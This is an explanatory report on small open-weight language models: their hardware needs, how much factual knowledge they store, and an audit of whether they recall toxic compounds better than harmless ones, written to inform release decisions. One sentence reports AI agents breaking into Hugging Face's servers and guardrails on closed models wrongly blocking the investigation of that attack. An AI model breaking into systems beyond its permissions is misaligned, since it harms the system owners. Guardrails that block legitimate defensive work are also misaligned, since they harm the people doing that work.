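# Small open-weight language models and chemical and biological misuse: what they know and how that bears on release

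## What are small open-weight models, and who can run them?

A small open-weight model is a language model (a program that takes in text and writes text in reply) that fits on a personal computer or phone and whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Such models have roughly 0.5 to 30 billion parameters. Google, Alibaba, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Meta publish them, and people use them to write code, summarise documents and answer questions without sending anything to a company's servers.

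Developers train these models on enormous collections of text that include chemistry and biology, some of it about toxic compounds and dangerous pathogens. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban an account or switch the model off, but it gives up most of that oversight if it publishes the weights. Safety researchers and governments therefore want to know how much hazardous knowledge small models hold, and whether it should count against releasing them.

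### Weights, and how training sets them

A parameter, or weight, is one number inside the model. To write a reply, the program splits the text so far into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, then repeatedly multiplies these numbers by the weights and adds up the results. This gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

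Developers first set a model's weights through pretraining. They start from random numbers, run trillions of tokens of text through the model, and after each batch adjust the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns facts from this text. If a solvent's boiling point appears often enough, the model learns to give high probability to the right digits after the words that introduce them, which is all it means for the model to "know" the boiling point.

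A pretrained model continues the text it is given, so it makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions. Refusal training is fine-tuning in which some of the requests are harmful and the example answers decline them. It changes how the model responds to such requests but does not remove the knowledge gained in pretraining. Some developers publish models from both stages. Google DeepMind, for example, released its Gemma 4 models in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

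"Open-weight" is narrower than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who call a release open share the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Outsiders can run and retrain the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check directly which documents went into it. Licences may forbid some uses, but developers have little means of enforcing them and cannot withdraw the weights once other people have copies.

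### How much memory a model takes

Whether a given machine can run a model depends mainly on whether the weights fit in its memory. The sum is short. Multiply the number of parameters by the number of bits that store each one, and divide by eight to get bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a common format for publishing weights, takes

7 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 14 billion bytes, or 14 GB.

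A model with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 GB when each weight is stored in 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 4, which engineers call quantization, means rounding each weight to one of 16 values instead of one of 65,536. The rounding reduces quality somewhat. Google limits the loss by simulating the rounding during training, and it reports that the resulting models perform almost identically to the full-precision ones.

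The 14 GB version needs a graphics card with 24 GB of memory or a well-equipped laptop. The 3.5 GB version fits on an ordinary laptop with 8 GB of memory, and on some phones. It does not need a graphics card, because common free software can run it on the main processor, though more slowly.

Running a model takes somewhat more memory than its parameters alone, because the program also needs working memory for the conversation, which grows with the conversation's length. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated the largest model that each of two gaming cards could run. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 6.6 GiB (a GiB is slightly larger than a GB) for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB of overhead. The limit was about 27 billion parameters on a 24 GB card and about 40 billion on a 32 GB card, which sold for under $2,500. Longer conversations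 lower both limits. Some models that reason at length before answering now produce 20,000 tokens on average, which would raise the working memory from 6.6 to about 15 GiB.

Models can also be compressed to fewer than four bits per parameter. In November 2026, PrismML published a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B that takes 5.9 GB (HeadTopics, *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される*, 2026), or about 1.75 bits per parameter. It still scores below the original on tests of multi-step computer work, though by less than PrismML's previous attempt did. If this kind of compression holds up, a 27-billion-parameter model will run on an ordinary laptop instead of requiring a gaming computer, and parameter count will become a poor way to define "small".

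Altering a model takes much more hardware than running it. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives practical minimums for Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer. The lightest kind of fine-tuning at 16 bits needs one data-centre card with 80 GB of memory, and retraining all the weights needs eight. People can rent these cards by the hour, and smaller models need less hardware.

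### The models in use in late 2026

Google's Gemma 4 is the best documented of the current families. It comes in five sizes. The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective" parameters. These two models also carry large lookup tables, so they take more memory than 2 or 4 billion parameters would suggest. The 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion parameters for any one token, but all 26 billion must be held in memory. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents the 12-billion-parameter version as a laptop model. For phones, Google also offers a more compressed E2B that needs about 1.1 GB, or 0.84 GB if it handles only text.

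Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model made by distillation, which means it was trained to imitate the outputs of a larger model, Meta's closed Muse Spark. Verdict reports that Meta measured the speed of a 17 GB compressed version on MacBooks and on a gaming graphics card.

The memory figures for Gemma below are Google's and include some overhead. The others are the bare product at 4 bits.

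| Model | Developer | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Size from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Google | 2 billion effective | 2.9 GB | Google |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Google | 4 billion effective | 4.5 GB | Google |
| Gemma 4 12B | Google | 12 billion | 6.7 GB | Google |
| Phi 4 | Microsoft | 15 billion | 7.5 GB | Epoch AI |
| gpt-oss-20B | OpenAI | 22 billion | 11 GB | Epoch AI |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral | 24 billion | 12 GB | Epoch AI |
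| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Google | 26 billion | 14.4 GB | Google |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | HeadTopics |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | 15 GB | Hugging Face |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31 billion | 17.5 GB | Google |

The Phi, gpt-oss and Mistral rows show versions from Epoch AI's August 2025 table, so newer ones may exist. Gemma 4 31B is slightly over the 30-billion-parameter line, but the difference is unimportant.

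In August, Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma had passed one billion downloads across all its versions. When Gemma 4 launched in April, the count was more than 400 million, and users had made over 100,000 variants, according to The Next Web (2026). LM Studio, a desktop program for running models locally, shows 7.9 million downloads on its *Gemma 4* page. Downloads are a loose measure of users. One developer's automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while someone who gets a model built into a phone may never download it separately, and Google planned to build its next on-device Android model on E2B and E4B. The evidence of Qwen3.8 27B's popularity is weaker still. It received more than 13,000 "likes" in its first month on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to Hugging Face's autumn report as relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's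 *Open source*.

### How far they trail the frontier

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and measured the time back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

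The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by field. An October 2026 entry in *Open-weight models*, Epoch's running list of its work on the subject, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

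All of this concerns open models of any size, and the leading ones are very large. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, so its weights would take up about 500 GB at 4 bits each. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models of July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and they argue against judging them all under one label. That seems right, and much of the public argument about open weights is about models too large for any laptop.

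Epoch's newest estimate that applies to small models, from August 2025, is that a single top gaming card could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions; 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam; 6.3 on a composite index; and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The lag was longest on LM Arena, which depends on human judgement instead of a fixed list of questions. This is consistent with Epoch's warning that developers often optimise small models for particular tests.

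That estimate is over a year old, but newer scores allow a rough check. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, scored Muse Glimmer about level with Kimi K2.5, a January 2026 model with 33 times as many parameters. Epoch's index places Kimi K2.5 between OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). Combining two different indices is crude, but it would put a model that runs on a good home computer a year or slightly more behind the frontier in August 2026. The long end of Epoch's range therefore looks about right, though the actual lag may be slightly longer.

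Neither lag measures hazardous knowledge. Both are based on tests of reasoning, coding and general science, and a small model can catch up on those without storing as many specialised facts. A model that is a year behind the frontier on these tests may know what the frontier model knew about toxic agents a year ago, but showing that requires separate evidence.

### Why people want them

Privacy is the benefit most specific to small models. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machine, so no outside company sees the text. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* makes the same case for banks' customer data.

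Open models also cost less to use. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, they are two to five months behind the best closed models and cost a tenth as much. That price comparison involves large hosted models, so it does not apply directly to small models that people run themselves. Someone who already owns a suitable computer pays for little beyond electricity.

Supporters also value independence from a supplier, who might raise prices, retire a model or refuse a legitimate job. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, safety guardrails on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack as an attack and blocked them, and it used open-weight models to help investigate, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies made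 a broader case for access and defence in a July letter to policymakers.

Open weights let researchers run experiments that a chat window does not allow, such as examining the numbers inside a model or retraining it to see what changes. Much of what is known about how models store facts comes from such work. The economic benefits are harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues think they are real, but concede that specific studies are scarce and argue by analogy with open science and open-source software. None of this shows how large the benefits of a particular release are, which a developer would need to know to weigh them against a risk.

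### Knowing, saying and helping

People who argue about small models and dangerous chemistry or biology often fail to distinguish between what information a model contains, whether it will output that information, and whether the output helps anyone do harm.

What a model knows depends on its weights, and testers can probe its recall by asking for facts without giving it a document or search engine. Whether it will say what it knows depends largely on refusal training, so a refusal is poor evidence of whether it knows the answer. A model may decline a question it could have answered correctly, and a fluent answer may be wrong. Whether an answer helps anyone do harm depends mostly on things outside the model, such as what the person already knew, what they could have found in a library or with a search engine, and whether they have the skill and materials to act on it. A model could state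 the hazard category of a thousand compounds and still help a malicious user no more than a reference book would. A model with poor recall might still help someone by explaining a document they already have, which a recall test would not measure.

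## How much can a small model remember, and which facts does it keep?

A model's weights occupy a fixed number of bits, so they can hold only a limited number of facts. To measure that limit, several groups have trained models on data they controlled, often invented facts, so that they could count how much information went in. Quizzing existing models is a poor way to measure it, because outsiders do not know which facts were in the training text or how often they appeared.

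### Capacity per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and wrote short biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on these biographies, then calculated the minimum number of bits each model must be storing, based on how accurately it predicted the details. A fact with N equally likely values takes log₂ N bits, so a birth date, which had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, takes about 16 bits.

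The answer was about 2 bits per parameter, and it barely changed with the model's size or shape or with the kind of data. A model with 1 billion parameters could therefore hold

1 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 250 million bytes, or 250 MB,

and one with 7 billion could hold 1,750 MB. The smaller of these is room for about 125 million facts the size of one of those birth dates. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the larger exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The models had not simply learned the biographies word for word, since they could also answer questions about the people.

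Real models store much less than this. The models reached 2 bits per parameter only when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and with 100 presentations capacity fell to 1 bit. Adding seven tokens of useless text, or junk, for every useful token cut capacity further, by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times but only 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times. Much of the internet is junk in this sense, and it mostly reduces how many of the rarer facts a model stores.

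In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used a different method and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained tiny models, with at most 7 million parameters, on random strings. These strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them, and the improvement in its predictions gives the number of bits it has stored. This measures raw memorisation, not the ability to answer questions. The figure also varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels, in which a different family of small models stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

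For facts that someone could ask about, 2 bits is the best of the three estimates, and it is best treated as an upper limit. The studies agree more about how capacity grows, which is roughly in proportion to model size. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found the same linear relationship using real company records instead of invented people.

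### What compression costs

Most people who run models at home use compressed versions, in which the weights are rounded to fewer bits, and this can reduce how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. At that rate, a 1-billion-parameter model can store about 88 MB and a 7-billion-parameter model about 610 MB.

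Even so, 4-bit models can be a good choice, because the same memory holds a bigger model. The table applies their figures to 3.5 GB of weights.

| Bits per weight | Parameters that fit in 3.5 GB | Knowledge per parameter | Total knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.75 billion | 2 bits | 440 MB |
| 8 | 3.5 billion | 2 bits | 875 MB |
| 4 | 7 billion | 0.7 bits | 610 MB |

The loss from rounding looks smaller in ordinary models. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall in three public models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. At 8 bits the models performed about as well as the originals. At 4 bits accuracy dropped, and it dropped further in the smaller model of a family, but the paper calls the damage modest. Accuracy tended to drop most for the kinds of fact that a model had recalled less reliably at full precision. The two results probably differ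 in part because Allen-Zhu and Li had packed their models to the limit with unrelated facts, which left no spare capacity to absorb the rounding.

Two other studies disagree about whether memory is especially sensitive to quantization. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three-quarters of its word-for-word memory of training passages at 4 bits, and slightly less than half of its general capability. On average, it correctly continued a memorised passage for 28 of 32 tokens before quantization and about 12 afterwards. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) finds that reasoning is the ability most sensitive to the number of bits, and that memorisation is less sensitive. The two findings are compatible if quantization disrupts reciting a passage more than recalling a fact, since one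 wrong token ends a recitation. Wang and colleagues' result is the most relevant to models in this size range, and it suggests that a 4-bit download keeps most of what the original could recall.

Wang and colleagues did not test models trained with the rounding simulated, such as Google's compressed Gemma models, and these may lose less. They also did not test models stored at fewer than 4 bits per parameter. A model stored at 1.75 bits per parameter, like PrismML's compressed Qwen3.8 27B, cannot hold 2 bits of knowledge in each parameter.

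### Size and frequency

A model's capacity limits how many facts it can hold, and which ones it keeps depends largely on how often each appeared in training. Lu and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same facts and found that the models memorised almost nothing accurately in fewer than about 35 passes. The models were also more likely to memorise frequent facts, and facts learned later overwrote earlier ones. A model relearns an overwritten fact if it appears every few minutes of training, but probably not if it appears only twice in the whole run.

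Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex index of scholarly literature, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service looked each one up and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record, and another language model judged whether it was relevant. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality between 0 and 1. The formula is

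quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the model's parameter count, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fitted constants are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. They give sensible scores only if P is in billions.

The main fit used the 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They came from four families and had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Size alone explained 42% of the variation in scores, and adding the topic's literature raised this to 60% (R² = 0.60). Putting round numbers into the formula gives the following scores.

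| Parameters | 100 works | 10,000 works | 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 30 billion | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of signal and noise. A network has to represent more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap, and retrieving one also picks up a little of many others. More parameters reduce the overlap and therefore the noise, while more text about a fact strengthens its signal. The model recalls the fact if the signal rises above the noise. They say this picture motivated the formula but does not prove it. Another result fits this picture well. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled more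 of the less-cited papers.

The formula also shows how much extra writing would make up for a smaller model. In the middle of the curve it is close to a straight line, and there a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by 0.224, while a tenfold increase in literature raised it by 0.080. Making up for a model ten times smaller therefore takes

0.224 ÷ 0.080 = 2.8 tenfold increases in literature, and 10^2.8 ≈ 630.

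A 7-billion-parameter model would need roughly 600,000 papers on a topic to recall it as well as a 70-billion-parameter model recalls a topic with 1,000 papers.

This number is rough. The 0.224 comes from the Llama family alone, while the 0.080 pools all four families, and because their ratio is an exponent, small changes in it change the result a lot. Mistral's slope of 0.218 would give about 530 times, Gemma's 0.238 would give about 940, and the constants of the full curve give about 1,650. A fair summary is hundreds to low thousands, so extra literature is still a very weak substitute for model size.

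The study has other limits, most of them stated in the paper. It is observational, so something else that varies with model size or the amount of literature could explain part of the result. It uses the number of papers on a topic to estimate how often the training text mentioned that topic, but this number also reflects how many separate facts the topic contains. All the questions were in English and about references, a kind of fact that may be unusually common in training text. The models could also choose which ten references to give, including the most famous ones, whereas a question about one particular fact allows no such choice. Smith co-founded the service that graded the references. His co-authors checked it against human reviewers without him and found 94.4% agreement, and every disagreement was over a real paper that the service had failed to confirm.

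Models of equal size can also differ by more than the formula suggests. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.322, while Qwen3 8B scored 0.054. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120B scored 0.136, less than half the Llama model's score. Parameter count gives a reasonable first guess at how much a model remembers, but finding out for a particular model requires testing it.

### Below the floor

Models at the bottom of the curve invent references rather than leave gaps. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues call this the floor regime. The model has learned what a reference looks like and fills the template with common words because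 it has nothing more specific to put there.

As models get larger, they shift gradually from inventing references to recalling them. The service fully verified 72% of the references from the 405-billion-parameter Llama and could not verify 13%, compared with 30% and 42% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The rest were real papers with an error in the reference, such as the wrong year or co-author. Someone who cannot check the references would find these errors harder to spot than a wholly invented paper.

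The size at which models score near the floor varies by family. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.082 and Gemma 3 12B only 0.113, both well below Llama's 8-billion-parameter model. At least in families with weaker recall, much of the small-model range is therefore at or near the floor for this kind of question.

### Newer models of the same size

Small models have improved quickly at reasoning and coding. If they had improved as quickly at storing facts, any estimate of what they know would go out of date within months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether they had, using 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, chosen so that nobody could work out the answers by reasoning. Many are about an institution's founding year or the work of a little-known computer scientist.

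Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then tested whether newer models did better at a given size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, the hard science test, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month.

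Models of a given size may still be getting slowly better at recalling facts. The top of Li's interval is 4 points a year, about what a model would gain from having 1.8 times as many parameters. Smith and colleagues' scores are mixed. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.326 and the slightly smaller Gemma 3 27B scored 0.220, but Llama 3.3 70B did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.446 against 0.607. Li also counts refusals as wrong answers, so if newer models refuse more often, their scores would hide some improvement. Still, none of these results show progress as rapid as that on reasoning tests. A small model that is a year behind the frontier on those tests may be many years behind in the facts it can recall, because adding parameters has been the only dependable way to store more facts.

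Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count predicts its factual scores better than the number of parameters it uses for each token. By that measure, Gemma 4 26B A4B belongs with the 26-billion-parameter models.

### Stored and not retrieved

A model that fails to answer may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If the model usually succeeded at either task, they counted the fact as stored. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage. Two questions asked for the fact in the usual direction (which club this band first played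 at) and two in reverse (which band first played at this club).

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had never stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share it had stored but could not retrieve grew, to as much as 40% when the model answered directly and 33% when it reasoned first. Part of this gap between storage and recall comes from the method, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either storage test, but counts as recalled only if it gets all four answers right. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts, so the share never stored would presumably be higher for specialist material.

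Large and small models fail on rare facts for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. The gap in storage between rare and popular facts was much wider in small models such as Gemma 3 4B, so much of what a small model cannot say about an obscure subject is not stored in the model at all.

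This affects how much a failed test proves. If a model has stored a fact but fails to give it, different wording or more room to reason may bring it out. If the fact is not in the weights, the model can only guess it or work it out from other facts. Calderon and colleagues found that, in the models built for reasoning, all of them large commercial ones, thinking before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known. Small models gain less reliably. In Smith and colleagues' data, reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.054 to 0.107 but lowered the scores of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. A wrong answer from a 1-billion-parameter model is therefore fairly good evidence that the knowledge is missing. A wrong answer from a 27-billion-parameter model is much weaker evidence, and a tester should ask in several ways before concluding that the model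 lacks the knowledge.

Models recognize an answer more easily than they produce it. They were generally no worse at reversed questions than at direct ones when they could pick the answer from a list, but nearly all did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer themselves. A model can therefore pass a multiple-choice test on facts it would not produce unprompted.

### What this predicts for chemistry

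None of these studies covered hazardous compounds. If the same pattern holds for chemistry, what a small model can recall about a compound should depend mainly on how much people have written about it. A small model should keep a good deal about compounds that appear in newspapers, school textbooks, histories, regulations and safety sheets, and almost nothing about the many that appear only in a few papers or one row of a database.

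The same should be true of the facts about one compound. Li found that an entity's fame helps models recall its name much more than its dates. For the most prominent entities in his test, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47%. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Texts that mention a famous bridge name it, but few give the year it opened. By analogy, a small model should know a notorious compound's name and the broad kind of harm it does, but not the technical details that only specialist sources repeat. It may well make those details up. Models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47% of the founding-year questions, since any plausible year can serve as an answer, but to less than 1% of questions about capital cities.

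The formula has no term for how dangerous a compound is. Danger could still affect recall indirectly, because people write more about compounds that have poisoned someone. If so, small models would recall toxic compounds better than harmless ones of similar complexity, even if no developer intended it. An audit can check this by comparing the two kinds directly. Developers can also change which compounds a model recalls by removing hazardous documents before training or by repeating rare scientific text, and outsiders usually cannot see whether they have done either.

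Size matters even among small models. Gemma 3 27B scored nearly three times as high as Gemma 3 4B on the reference test. A 30-billion-parameter model should remember many compounds that a model small enough to run on a phone does not, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

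## Do language models know toxic compounds better than harmless ones?

The most direct evidence comes from *Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* (Creo and Correa, 2025), which measured how well twelve open-weight models predicted the structures of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic compounds. Every model predicted the toxic ones better. Creo and Correa conclude that the models have a built-in bias towards toxic compounds, which they call a vulnerability.

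The measurement is probably sound, but the difference could have several causes. Some would mean that models do know more about toxic compounds, and others only that the toxic structures are easier to write down.

### Perplexity

The audit's measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts a text. Let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities that the model gave to the text's N tokens, predicting each from the ones before it. Then

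perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N).

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if the probability is 0.25, the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A single badly predicted token can raise the perplexity a lot. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 have a perplexity of about 7.4.

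To score a compound this way, a tester has to write it as text. Chemists usually do this with SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of characters. Ethanol, for example, is written CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a row. The notation omits the hydrogens because a chemist can infer them. Parentheses mark branches, and matching digits mark where a ring closes.

General-purpose models have been trained on a fair amount of SMILES. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-7B write mostly valid SMILES without being shown any examples, which would be very unlikely if their training text lacked the notation. LLaMA2-7B is an old model, and small by the standard used here.

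Perplexity is well suited to auditing open-weight models because anyone with the weights can compute it. The test does not require the model to answer questions, so refusals cannot affect the result. It also produces no hazardous text.

### The audit's result

Creo and Correa's abstract says that the difference was statistically significant, but it does not say how large it was. With 1,000 compounds in each group, even a very small difference would be significant. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is

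√(1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.045 standard deviations,

so a gap of 0.09 standard deviations would pass the usual 5% test. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap that small would mean that a toxic compound picked at random had lower perplexity than a random non-toxic one about 52.5% of the time, instead of 50%. The real gap may be much larger, but significance alone does not show it.

The agreement among all twelve models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all tested on the same 2,000 compounds and probably learned from much of the same web text. If the models were independent and there was no real difference between the two sets, the chance that all twelve would do better on the toxic set would be 1 in 4,096. But if the toxic compounds on the list happened to have simpler structures, all twelve models would do better on them for that reason.

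The abstract does not include the models' names or sizes, or whether the gap changes with size, so readers cannot tell from it whether a model for a phone differs in this respect from one for a gaming computer. The paper was one of 32 posters in the programme of the *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025), and workshop papers usually receive lighter review than main-conference papers.

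### What counts as toxic

Creo and Correa sorted their compounds by GHS08, the "health hazard" symbol in the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System (GHS) for labelling chemicals. The symbol, a human figure with a starburst on the chest, mostly covers slow or delayed harms: cancer, genetic damage that can pass to children, reduced fertility or harm to an unborn child, and organ damage from repeated exposure. It also covers organ damage from a single exposure, allergic reactions in the airways, and lung injury from liquids that enter the windpipe when swallowed.

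Benzene and ordinary lamp oil both carry this symbol, and many cancer drugs meet its criteria. These compounds require careful handling, but few of them would interest someone planning an attack.

The GHS has a separate symbol, the skull and crossbones, for compounds that can kill quickly in small doses. Some fast-acting poisons carry this symbol but not GHS08, though a compound can carry both. Sorting compounds by GHS08 alone would put those poisons in the non-toxic group. Creo and Correa do not say in the abstract whether they removed them.

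The Chemical Weapons Convention classifies chemicals to determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but lists only certain chemicals in its three schedules. A chemical's place in the schedules depends on whether anyone has developed it as a weapon, whether it is an ingredient for making one, and how much of it industry uses for legitimate purposes. Some chemicals are listed because of what people can make from them, not because they are especially poisonous themselves.

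An audit based on GHS08 therefore mostly covers industrial chemicals, fuels and medicines. Its results could be correct for those compounds and still provide little evidence about what models know of chemical weapons. Testing acutely toxic and scheduled compounds as separate groups would be more useful for assessing the risk of attacks.

A compound may also lack the GHS symbol because nobody has studied it, since the GHS classifies compounds on available data and does not require new tests. If the non-toxic group contains many such compounds, the audit partly compares well-studied chemicals with obscure ones.

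### More attention, more text

People write more about toxic compounds because regulators set limits on them, manufacturers issue safety sheets, courts hear cases about them and newspapers report spills. This extra text alone could make models remember toxic compounds better, as the previous section suggested.

The best evidence that attention matters in chemistry comes from much larger models. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) asked 22 frontier models for measured or calculated properties of molecules from 12 datasets, to find out when a model was recalling a published value and when it was estimating one. A chemist can estimate a molecule's solubility from its structure, but usually can't get the third digit right, because that digit is normally within the measurement error. So Busch and colleagues counted how many of the answers with a correct first digit also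 had the second and third digits right. Guessing from the general spread of values would get each further digit right about one time in ten, or more often where the values cluster.

Sixteen of the 22 models recalled values from a dataset on acute toxicity at rates above this baseline, and 15 did so for each of two datasets on solubility in water. When the researchers set the models' reasoning to its lowest level, the number fell to four for each of the three datasets. By this count, models recall toxicity data about as widely as solubility data, which few people would consider hazardous.

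Exposure in training text did predict recall. Busch and colleagues searched three open collections of such text and found that the more often a dataset's molecules appeared in documents, the higher its best recall rate was (a correlation of 0.88). The correlation covers only 12 datasets, and the researchers could not tell whether it also held for individual molecules within a dataset, because they could not separate the effect of frequency from that of molecule size. They also did not test small models. Still, the result fits the idea that models remember whichever chemicals people write about.

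Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models*, found a similar pattern in chemical tasks such as editing a molecule or working out its formula. They grouped molecules by how often they occur in PubChem, a large public database. When three frontier models received the molecules as SMILES, accuracy was 42% for the middle group and 20% for the least familiar one. With a notation that listed every atom and bond, accuracy was between 76% and 80% for every group. The models apparently relied on having seen the SMILES before.

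If attention explains the audit's result, Creo and Correa are still right that models know toxic compounds better. They themselves suggest that the bias may come from patterns in the training data. But the claim that the vulnerability is "intrinsic" would need changing, because a developer who trained on different text would get a different result. The extra knowledge would also be concentrated in the compounds that are easiest to look up.

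### Easier strings

The gap could also come from the way the structures are written. In that case, lower perplexity would not reflect extra knowledge of toxic compounds.

Length is one possible cause. Perplexity is an average per token, which only partly corrects for length. The first token of a structure is hard to predict because the model has no earlier characters to go on, and this token has less effect on the average in a longer string. Suppose a model gives the first token a probability of 0.01 and every later token 0.5. Perplexity is then about 4.4 for a structure with 5 tokens and about 2.4 for one with 20, although the model is equally good at predicting both. This effect lowers perplexity for the group with longer strings. But small molecules tend to appear in more documents, which lowers perplexity for the group with shorter strings. The direction of the overall bias therefore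 depends on the compounds chosen.

Some structures are also repetitive. Octane is CCCCCCCC in SMILES, and a model with no octane in its training data could predict most of that string after the first few letters. Octane and many similar liquid hydrocarbons carry the GHS08 symbol because of the danger to the lungs, so using that symbol to define the toxic group brings in some very simple structures. If the non-toxic group contains more natural products or complicated drugs, the toxic group will have lower perplexity even in a model with no memory of individual compounds.

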